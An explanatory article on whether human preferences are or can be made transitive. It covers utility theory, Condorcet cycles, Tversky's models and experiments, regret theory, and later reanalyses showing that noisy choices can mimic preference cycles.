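# Can human preferences be made transitive?

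## What does it mean for preferences to be transitive?

A preference is a comparison of value that a person or group makes between two things. Maria's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. For example, if she prefers soup to salad and salad to a sandwich, she must also prefer soup to a sandwich for her preferences to be transitive. Economists and decision theorists usually assume that a rational person's preferences are transitive. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that actual people's preferences are, and some doubt that they ought to be. This matters because the standard way to represent what a person wants, assigning a number to each option, works only if the person's preferences are transitive.

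### Preference, indifference and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the standard definitions on a single relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means the person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent between them if both hold. In ordinary speech, "prefer" nearly always means the strict relation.

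Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. She can be indifferent between the two, but she must have a view on how they compare. Someone who has no view on whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has a gap in her preferences. Some gaps close when the person thinks harder or learns more, and others may never close. Many are harmless, since a person who knows that she prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose from the five without ranking the other four.

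Preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The same rule then holds for strict preference. Suppose Maria strictly prefers A to B and B to C. By transitivity, A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then since A ≽ B, transitivity would imply C ≽ B, which contradicts her strict preference for B over C. So she strictly prefers A to C.

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring soup to salad, salad to a sandwich, and a sandwich to soup. Transitive preferences cannot contain such a cycle, because the first two preferences imply preferring soup to a sandwich. Weak preferences can form a circle without violating transitivity, but Collins points out in *Rationality* that this requires the person to be indifferent between all the options in the circle.

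Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. The classic example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar, the second with one grain, the third with two, and so on up to 999. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between each cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

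Intransitive indifference can lead to a true cycle of preferences, as in a case from the philosopher George Schumm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, but likes the red ball in box 3 as much as either. She prefers the green ball in box 2 to the one in box 3, but likes the one in box 1 as much as either. She prefers the blue ball in box 3 to the one in box 1, but likes the one in box 2 as much as either. When she compares boxes 1 and 2, only the red balls make a difference to her, so she prefers box 1. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green balls, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue balls, which completes the cycle.

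### Utility numbers and the best option

A utility function represents preferences by giving each option a number, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

Preferences that can be represented by numbers must be complete and transitive, because for any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. If someone preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the numbers u assigned to the options would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

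For the other half, it is enough to count. Let u(A) be the number of options, A itself included, that the person finds no better than A. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity everything that B matches or beats, A matches or beats as well, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If she strictly prefers A to B, A's count is higher by at least one, since A counts itself and B does not count A. With soup over salad over a sandwich, soup gets 3, salad 2 and the sandwich 1. (Infinite sets need a further condition. If a person always wants more of one good and looks at a second good only to break ties, and both goods come in continuous amounts, her preferences are complete and transitive and still have no utility function.)

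The coffee drinker therefore has no utility function in this sense. But a looser kind can represent her preferences. Each cup gets a number that falls with every grain, and she prefers one cup to another only when its number is higher by more than a threshold, set by what she can taste. If the threshold can vary from pair to pair, such numbers can represent the strict preferences over any finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycle. Even these numbers can't represent a cycle, because each preferred option would still need the higher number.

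A cycle can also leave someone without a best option. Whether Maria picks soup, salad or a sandwich, she prefers something else on the menu. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her preferences therefore don't guide her choice at all, because they don't settle whether she should choose any of the three or none. This problem depends on the menu. If it also included a pizza that she preferred to all three, she would have a best option again.

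Choice requires only that preferences have no cycles, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. Suppose a person starts with any option on a finite menu and keeps moving to one she prefers. If her preferences have no cycle, she never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually reach one that nothing else on the menu beats. If they have a cycle, she may keep moving forever. The coffee drinker's preferences have no cycle, so the process ends at a cup with little or no sugar.

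### Three voters and no winner

Cycles are easiest to see in groups. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician and political philosopher Condorcet noticed that majority votes can run in a circle even when every voter's own preferences are perfectly transitive. Three voters and three options are enough:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
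| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox. Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

The group can still reach a decision by holding the votes in sequence, but the result then depends on the order. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first and the winner meets A, A wins. If C meets A first and the winner meets B, B wins. A chairman who knows the three rankings can therefore choose the winner by setting the order.

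Most sets of rankings do not produce a cycle under majority voting. Three voters can each hold any of six strict rankings of three options, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or about 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. How often the paradox arises depends on which rankings people hold.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

The voters' table contains only ordinal information, which is the order of the options but not the distances between them. Utility numbers can be purely ordinal too. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for soup, salad and a sandwich reproduce Maria's ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal information adds the relative sizes of the differences, just as 43 degrees is as far above 41 as 29 is above 27. The usual way to get cardinal information about preferences is through gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined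 in 1944. Suppose Maria can have either a salad for certain or a lottery that gives her soup with probability p and a sandwich otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.9, the salad lies nine tenths of the way up from the sandwich to the soup. If she is indifferent when p is 0.2, it lies only a fifth of the way up. The method assumes that her preferences over gambles are themselves orderly. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so comparing Maria's numbers with Tom's is not enough to tell which of them cares more about lunch.

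### A dispute about Savage's first axiom

The question of whether human preferences could be *made* transitive comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The discussion was prompted by the post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, which covers the axioms in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage wanted to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities solely from its preferences between actions. He treated an action as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one consequence if it rains and another if it does not. His first axiom, P1, is that preferences between actions are complete and transitive. The post justifies completeness on the grounds that an agent facing two actions must pick one or be indifferent,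 but for transitivity it only calls the intuition "pretty clear".

One commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* disagreed. If an agent consists of simpler submodules, which is very roughly how brains seem to work, and its actions come from polling them, then, the commenter wrote, "Bam, voting paradox. Transitivity is out." For example, if three submodules rank A, B and C as Condorcet's three voters do and decide by majority, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Voting paradox with a single voter*, a journal article on choice under risk, makes a similar point in its abstract about attributes of the options. An individual who combines several attributes into an overall preference can face the same paradox as a society that combines its members' rankings.

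A commenter on the forum replied that neural signals represent things cardinally rather than ordinally, so the voting paradoxes "probably won't apply". The commenter added that even if human preferences are not even approximately transitive, it would probably be useful to come up with some "transativization" [sic] of them.

The sceptic did not accept the first part, arguing that signals at a synapse are close to digital, since to a first approximation the synapse either fires or does not, and that what the brain does with them is far more complicated than any ranking or weighted sum. The sceptic claimed only that nobody should take transitivity as an axiom when a simple toy model breaks it, and gave the example of a person with dieting problems who prefers starving to a hot fudge sundae, celery to starving, and a hot fudge sundae to celery. The reply was that such cases usually reflect a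 measurement problem, not anything the person would endorse on reflection. The sceptic granted that this might be so, but answered that reflection is slow and the number of possible actions is astronomical, so nobody can check them all for consistency.

Another comment in the thread explains why cardinal information would help. The agent could ask each submodule about gambles as well as options, for instance whether it would take B over an even chance of A or C. If the submodules answer consistently, each has a utility function, and the agent can take a weighted sum of them. Suppose Condorcet's three voters are the submodules, and each scores the options out of ten. The first gives A 10, B 9 and C 0; the second gives B 10, C 2 and A 0; the third gives C 10, A 3 and B 0. With equal weights, the totals are 19 for B, 13 for A and 12 for C. Ranking options by their totals always gives a transitive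 order, though here two of the three submodules still prefer A to B. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights could put another option first. Showing that an agent could add up cardinal scores also doesn't show that a brain does.

lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had made the claim about neurons in a bolder form on the same forum. His subject was how an AI might combine the values of many people, and he argued that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, in a natural unit, action potentials per second. That would give a way around Arrow's theorem, a general result about the limits of combining rankings. His readers had doubts. Kaj Sotala suspected a dangerous oversimplification of a very complex system. Wei Dai objected that even if a brain does use one particular scale internally,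 that is no moral reason to weigh its owner's wishes against other people's on that scale. Wei Dai's objection concerns fairness between people, so it has less force against submodules of one brain, where the scale matters as a fact about how the person comes to choose. Sotala's doubt applies to both cases.

### Three separate questions

The commenters on Savage's axiom were arguing about several things at once. One was whether people have preference cycles at all. That is a question for experiment, but it is hard to test because the same choices can have different explanations. A dieter who picks the sundae on Monday and the celery on Tuesday may have a cycle, may have changed her mind, or may have slipped. A toy model of a brain that polls its submodules shows that cycles are possible, but not how common they are.

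An experiment that finds a cycle in a person's preferences does not settle whether she is making a mistake and ought to get rid of it. The best-known argument that she is making a mistake is the money pump, in which a trader offers her a series of swaps, each for something she prefers, and charges her a little each time, until she is back where she started with less money.

"Transativization" is the task of rebuilding a transitive order from choices that lack one. This is always possible in a trivial sense, since one could ignore the choices and rank the options alphabetically. It is harder to find a rule that respects the person's choices and can plausibly claim to give her own order. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a later forum post, treats preferences as a graph, with an arrow for each preference, and looks for a consistent graph that requires the least editing.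 In *The transitive core*, Nishimura lists properties that a sensible rule for inferring someone's true preferences should have, and proves that exactly one rule has them all.

What such a rule can do depends on whether intransitive choices are mistakes. Nishimura assumes that they are, in which case the rule recovers a transitive order the person already had. But if the dieter really does rank the three options in a cycle, there is no such order to recover, and anyone who supplies one is changing her preferences.

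## How can one person's preferences run in a circle?

A person's preferences can run in a circle even if her brain doesn't contain the voting submodules that the sceptic on the forum assumed to derive a cycle. Most options differ in several attributes, such as price, size or probability of winning, and some ordinary ways of weighing attributes lead to cycles. Someone who follows one of them gives the same answer whenever she faces the same pair, so her cycles don't come from slips or changes of mind.

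### Counting the attributes

Suppose Maria is comparing three possible husbands, and scores each from 1 to 3 on intelligence, looks and wealth:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers whichever of two men is ahead on more attributes. She prefers A to B because A is ahead on intelligence and looks, B to C because B is ahead on intelligence and wealth, and C to A because C is ahead on looks and wealth. This is Condorcet's table again, with attributes in place of voters. The men rank A, B, C on intelligence; B, C, A on wealth; and C, A, B on looks.

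In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May argued that people who judge by many criteria should be expected to have cyclic preferences, and that they do. In his experiment, people chose between pairs of potential marriage partners, each of whom lacked one of three qualities. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant portion of the participants gave the same cycle. This suggests they weren't answering at random, since random answers would produce cycles in both directions about equally often.

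May concluded that utility theory cannot represent, even approximately, the preferences people have in many economic situations. But Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the classic psychological paper on the subject, listed May's experiment among several that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. This version of transitivity allows for some inconsistency, since a person counts as preferring A to B if she chooses A more than half the time. More recently, Wang, He and He, in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Of the eight models they fitted to the choices, the four with transitive preferences did better overall than the four that allow cycles.

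Even a genuine cycle among May's partners would not show that people were counting attributes. If each partner lacks one quality, a person comparing two of them might ask which defect is worse. Someone who minds plainness more than poverty, dullness more than plainness, and poverty more than dullness would give the same cycle as Maria.

Comparing options by counting the attributes on which each is better can produce a cycle only when there are at least three attributes. With two, an option wins only if it is better on one attribute and at least as good on the other, and that relation is transitive.

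### Ignoring small differences

A person who compares options on only two attributes can have circular preferences if they ignore small differences in one of them. Suppose Maria is buying a pen. If one pen is more than 2 points better in quality, she takes the better pen. Otherwise she takes the cheaper one.

| Pen | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | $1 |
| b | 3 | $2 |
| c | 5 | $3 |

Pens a and b are only 2 points apart, so she takes a, which is cheaper. She takes b over c for the same reason. But c is 4 points better than a, so she takes c over a, which makes her preferences circular.

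This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because Maria considers price only when quality doesn't settle the matter, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. A semiorder is an ordering with a threshold below which differences don't count, like the coffee drinker's ordering of her 1,000 cups. Her preferences had no cycle, but they would have one if each cup cost slightly less than the one with a grain less sugar. She would then prefer each cup to the more expensive one before it, all the way to the cup with 999 grains, but she would still prefer the first cup to the last.

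Whether Maria has a cycle over the three pens depends on her threshold. If it were below 2 points, she would always choose by quality, and would prefer c to b and b to a. If it were 4 points or more, she would always choose by price, and would prefer a to b and b to c. Both orders are transitive. She has a cycle only when the threshold is at least 2 points but below 4, because the quality differences between a and b and between b and c are then too small to count, while the difference between a and c is large enough.

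A threshold can seem sensible when information is unreliable. Tversky imagined an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores contain errors. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer prefers the higher scorer. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally bright and prefers the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The employer could allow for error without creating a cycle by shrinking every IQ difference in the same proportion, instead of using a threshold, and then adding points for experience.

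Tversky thought that people make some real purchases this way. His example was a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a compact car, for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and he accepts because the difference seems negligible. He then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and continues until he has every accessory and the price is $2,593. He may now prefer the simplest car, because he isn't willing to spend $504 on the extras, even though each seemed worth buying. Many buyers would never notice the circle, because after moving from one option to a second and then to a third, they have little reason to compare the third with the first.

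Psychologists have since proposed other rules of this type. One is the priority heuristic, proposed in 2006 to describe how people choose between gambles. *Risky decision making* classes it as a lexicographic semiorder, a type of model that can violate transitivity.

### Adding up transformed differences

A threshold is an extreme way to discount small differences, but a person can also discount them gradually. Suppose Maria squares the difference in quality between two pens, so that 2 points count as 4 and 4 points count as 16, and counts each dollar of difference in price as 6. Pen b's quality advantage over a counts as 4 and its price disadvantage as 6, so she prefers a. The same numbers apply to b and c, so she prefers b. Between a and c, c's quality advantage counts as 16 and its price disadvantage as 12, so she prefers c. This is the same cycle as before, although she has taken every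 difference into account.

Maria is now following what Tversky called the additive-difference model. Let u₁(x) be the value that a person sees in option x's first attribute, u₂(x) the value of its second, and so on for n attributes. She prefers x to y exactly when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Each function φ turns the difference on one attribute into a contribution to the total. Tversky required these functions to be continuous and increasing, so that a larger advantage always counts for more. He also required φ(−d) = −φ(d), so that an advantage of a given size counts equally whether x or y has it. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case, in which φ for quality is zero up to the threshold and then jumps. Counting attributes is another, in which every advantage contributes 1, whatever its size.

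If every φ is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the difference by a fixed positive number, the model reduces to something simpler. The person might as well add up the weighted values of each option's attributes and choose the option with the higher total. Her preferences are then transitive, because the totals are numbers. Tversky's theorem gives the exact conditions under which the model is transitive:

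- With one attribute, it always is.
- With two attributes, it is transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of scale: φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more attributes, it is transitive if and only if every function is linear.

The theorem counts only attributes on which the options differ. With a single attribute, the person always prefers the option that scores higher, so her preferences can't run in a circle. The other two conditions can be derived from trades that leave her indifferent.

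Suppose there are two attributes and Maria counts each dollar as 4, not 6. She is then indifferent between pens a and b, since 2 extra points of quality and one extra dollar each count as 4. She is also indifferent between b and c. But she prefers c to a, because the quality difference of 4 points counts as 16 and the $2 price difference counts as only 8. If her preferences were transitive, she would be indifferent between a and c. Her preferences can be transitive only if, whenever a gain on one attribute exactly makes up for a loss on the other, twice the gain makes up for twice the loss. The same must hold for three times, half, and every other multiple, which is only possible if the two functions have the same shape.

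The functions need not be linear, however. If Maria squares the price differences as well, doubling both differences multiplies both contributions by four, so the larger one stays larger. More generally, if the functions have the same shape and both differences are on the same scale, transforming the differences doesn't change which is larger, so she always favours the option with the larger difference.

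A third attribute removes this freedom, because she may now have to weigh two small advantages against one large disadvantage. The two-attribute condition still applies to any pair of attributes when the options tie on the third, so after rescaling, all three attributes share a single function φ. Suppose φ squares each difference, and consider three options with these values:

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
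|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 0 |

She is indifferent between x and y, because y gains 1 on the first attribute and loses 1 on the third. She is indifferent between y and z, because z gains 1 on the second and loses 1 on the third. But compared with x, z gains 1 on each of the first two attributes and loses 2 on the third. The gains count as 1 + 1 = 2 and the loss counts as 4, so she prefers x to z.

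She would be indifferent only if φ(1) + φ(1) equaled φ(2). The same argument works for gains of any size, so transitivity requires φ(d) + φ(e) = φ(d + e) for all d and e. Among continuous functions, only linear ones satisfy this equation.

The example involves two cases of indifference, but it becomes a true preference cycle if y's first value and z's first and second values are all raised slightly, to 1.1. She then prefers y to x, since 1.21 is more than 1, and z to y for the same reason. She still prefers x to z, because the two gains together count as only 2.42 against a loss that counts as 4.

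Tversky's theorem assumes that the attributes vary continuously enough for the required options to exist, and shows that a nonlinear function produces a violation of transitivity somewhere among them. It does not show that a person will encounter a violation in an ordinary set of options. Tversky thought that an experimenter who didn't know the shape of the functions could find it very difficult to locate violations, so he designed his gambles and job-like selection tasks around the lexicographic semiorder.

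The theorem also means that transitive choices don't prove that a person gives each option an overall value, because she may be looking at only one attribute. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues fitted a simplified additive-difference model to individual choices from six replications of Tversky's lottery task. They found that many of the transitive patterns matched simple rules based on a single attribute, and that the same model fitted many people whose choices were intransitive.

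### Choosing the likelier winner

Gambles can produce a cycle even when each has only one kind of prize. Consider three lotteries, each of which pays one of three prizes with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

Suppose the lotteries are independent and Maria prefers whichever is more likely to pay more. There are nine equally likely combinations of prizes from A and B. A's $2 and $4 each beat only B's $1, and its $9 beats all three of B's prizes, so A wins in five of the nine. B beats C in five, twice with its $6 and three times with its $8. C beats A in five, once with its $3, twice with its $5 and twice with its $7. Maria therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in each pair the lottery she prefers has a 5/9 chance of paying more.

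Steinhaus and Trybula described this effect in 1959, and gave the strength of steel bars as an application. With three batches of bars, a random bar from the first can be probably stronger than one from the second, one from the second probably stronger than one from the third, and one from the third probably stronger than one from the first. In any such cycle of three independent lotteries, at least one of the three winning probabilities must be about 61.8 per cent or lower.

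Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, connect this to Condorcet's paradox. The three lotteries have 27 equally likely combinations of prizes. No two prizes are the same, so each combination gives a ranking of the lotteries from best to worst. If each combination is treated as a voter, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 15 votes to 12.

Someone might have good reason to care only about which option pays more, and not about how much more. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards a broker for choosing the portfolio that earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B pays $3 million for certain. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats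 A with probability 5/9. If the broker compared only A with B and B with C, and used transitivity to infer that A is better than C, she would choose A over C and lower her chance of the reward.

The cycle arises only when the portfolios compete in pairs. If all three compete at once, A comes first with probability 4/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 2/9. The broker then has a transitive ranking, with A as the best choice.

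The rule is much less attractive for someone who keeps the money herself, because it ignores how much she wins or loses by. If she followed it, she would prefer $2 for certain to a lottery with a 49 per cent chance of $1 million and a 51 per cent chance of $1. Butler and Pogrebna accept that very few people may simply choose the likelier winner. They use the rule mainly to help find lotteries over which people with other preferences might also have cycles.

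### Anticipating regret

A person's preferences can also run in a circle if she gives large differences disproportionate weight. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, someone choosing between gambles x and y considers how she will feel if the one she rejects turns out better. The theory is an additive-difference model in which the attributes are the possible states of the world, such as which ball comes out of an urn. For each state, she subtracts the utility of y's payoff from the utility of x's, transforms the difference by a function φ, and multiplies the result by the state's probability. She prefers x to y if the sum is positive. If φ is linear, this is the same as maximizing expected utility. In regret theory, φ typically grows faster than the difference, so one large regret outweighs several small ones that add up to the same amount.

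Maria's table of husbands can serve as an example. Let the three columns be equally likely draws from an urn, and let the scores be prizes in dollars:

| Gamble | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| B | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| C | $1 | $3 | $2 |

All three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes, so anyone who judges each gamble on its own should be indifferent between them. If Maria chooses A over B, she gains $1 on red and $1 on green but loses $2 on blue. If she squares the differences, the gains count as 2 and the loss as 4, so she prefers B to A. The other two comparisons involve the same differences in a different order, so she also prefers C to B and A to C. If she cared only about which gamble was more likely to pay more, all three preferences would be reversed, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three colors.

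The direction of a cycle therefore hints at the rule that produced it. In one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets of lotteries, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. Someone who chose whichever lottery was more likely to pay more would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The most common pattern among participants was the opposite cycle, with Y preferred to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

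That counts against the likelier-winner rule as a description of how people choose, at least for these lotteries, but it doesn't show that they were anticipating regret. Earlier experiments often set out the gambles in a table of states, as above, which makes it easy to see what you would have won by choosing differently. Butler and Pogrebna used independent lotteries partly to avoid encouraging such comparisons.

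Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, looked for the cycles in experiments. *Risky decision making* judges their evidence inconclusive because transitive models could also explain the data.

### One attribute at a time

Under all of these rules, a person compares the options attribute by attribute, or state by state, before forming an overall value for either. If she first valued each option separately, her preferences could not form a cycle, and Tversky points out that this is true however she arrived at the values. In the rules that lead to cycles, what counts in b's favour depends on which pen it is compared with. It is a better pen than a, but by too little to matter, while its lower price counts in its favour against c.

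Comparing options attribute by attribute is not enough to produce a cycle, since with linear functions it gives the same answers as valuing each option separately. But it is a natural way to choose because it has practical advantages. It is easier to judge how much more intelligent one job applicant is than another than to judge the combined worth of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability, because the first comparison involves only one kind of quantity. If one option is slightly better in every respect, comparing the attributes in turn makes this obvious, while two separate overall judgements might obscure it. People can also cancel out differences that are roughly equal. Someone choosing between two houses may decide that the better style of one makes up for the better location of the other, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

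Butler and Pogrebna cite eye-tracking experiments as evidence that people do compare options in this way, at least when the options are close in overall value. How the options are presented may also matter. Tversky suggested that voters are more likely to judge each candidate separately if the candidates appear one at a time and each covers all the issues. If all the candidates address one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them issue by issue. On this view, the same voter could have a preference cycle after the second kind of campaign but not after the first.

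## Do people really have cycles, or are their choices only noisy?

Tversky designed his gambles to test whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles in the choices of people who ignore small differences, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. Many psychologists took his results as proof that real cycles exist. But people often give different answers to the same question, and this variation can look like a cycle when there is none.

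### Tversky's experiment

Each of the five gambles offered a chance of winning a sum of money, and otherwise paid nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each prize as a number on a card but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. He expected some people to ignore the chances when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, so they would choose a over b, b over c, and so on. The chances of winning in a and e differ by 4/24, so he expected the same people to choose e over a, completing a cycle.

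Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates. In a preliminary session, each of them chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles, and three times between a and e. Eight of the 18 usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but preferred e to a. Only those eight went on to the main experiment. Once a week for five weeks, they chose four times between each pair of the five gambles, which made 20 choices for each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

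Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. The first participant, for example, chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent. For five of the participants, Tversky calculated that the violations were too large to be due to chance.

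One participant explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." After hearing what transitivity meant, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

### Slips

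If a person's answers vary when the same question is repeated, a single cycle is weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options. There are eight equally likely patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles, so this person will produce a cycle a quarter of the time without having any preferences.

A person with a firm ranking can also produce cycles by mistake. Suppose Maria prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 8.1 per cent of the time, because this takes only one mistake. The reverse cycle takes two, so she gives it only 0.9 per cent of the time. One cycle can therefore be nine times as common as its reverse even though nobody has cyclic preferences. This is a problem for experiments that relied on comparing how often people gave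 a cycle and its reverse, including those on regret by Loomes and colleagues.

To allow for slips, Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity. Let p(A,B) be the probability that a person chooses A over B. Her choices pass the test if p(A,C) is at least 1/2 whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Maria passes because she gives her true answer to each question more than half the time.

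### Changes of mind

A person's answers can also vary because her preferences do. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell a story about a student who meets his adviser three times a week, and each time offers her a choice of two places: the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching:

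| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Over the year she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Since p(A,C) is 1/3, her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. But her preferences are never cyclic, because each day she ranks the places by distance. Her three rankings are the same as those of the voters in Condorcet's paradox, so tallying her choices over the year produces a cycle, as majority voting does.

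The adviser's choices fit a random preference model, in which a person always chooses by a transitive ranking, but the ranking may change from one moment to the next. p(A,B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

The model still limits what a person's choices can look like. Suppose she ranks A above B 90 per cent of the time, and B above C 90 per cent of the time. Each of these fails to hold only 10 per cent of the time, so both must hold at least 80 per cent of the time. Whenever both hold, she also ranks A above C, so she must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, p(A,C) must be at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1, which is the same as

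p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she satisfies it, even though she violates weak stochastic transitivity. The reverse can also happen. A second adviser might choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. She satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but for her the left side is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce her choices.

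When people must choose one option from each pair and there are at most five options, the model requires only that the triangle inequality hold for every three options, in every order. If it does, some mixture of strict rankings would produce exactly those choice probabilities.

### The case against Tversky's cycles

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's eight participants, they found that six had violated it for at least one set of three gambles. But with only 20 choices per pair, small violations can arise by chance. Only one participant's violations were clearly too large to be chance, and another's were borderline. Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they seemed likely to have cycles, so one clear case was not much evidence of cycles.

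Tversky's statistics also contained an error. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong distribution to test whether the violations of weak stochastic transitivity could be due to chance. By their corrected test, only one participant's violations were significant. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the 20 years before their own article, and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

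They then reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. In 107 data sets that combined the answers of different people, they found only four significant violations of the triangle inequality, about as many as chance would produce. This is weak evidence about individuals, because people with opposite cycles can cancel each other out in pooled data. Only two earlier studies had tested individuals many times without first selecting those who seemed likely to have cycles. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found them in four of twelve birds.

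Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's, with the prizes raised to match 2007 prices; a set of cash gambles that all had average winnings of $8.80; and a set with prizes such as 15 sandwiches or 40 movie rentals. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in a set. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. Two violations in 54 tests is no more than one would expect by chance, although two chance violations would be more likely to come from different students.

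The experiment also showed that counting cycles can be misleading. With Tversky's gambles, the student who violated the triangle inequality gave 29 cyclic sets of answers out of a possible 200, while another student gave 39 but satisfied the inequality perfectly. A person who is nearly indifferent between the gambles will produce many cycles because their choices are close to random. Tversky's method made this more likely, because participants could not answer that they had no preference.

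Regenwetter and colleagues concluded there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. To check their test's sensitivity, they simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities violated the triangle inequality, and the test detected 76.6 per cent of them. But a person can have cyclic preferences without violating the inequality.

### Separating errors from preferences

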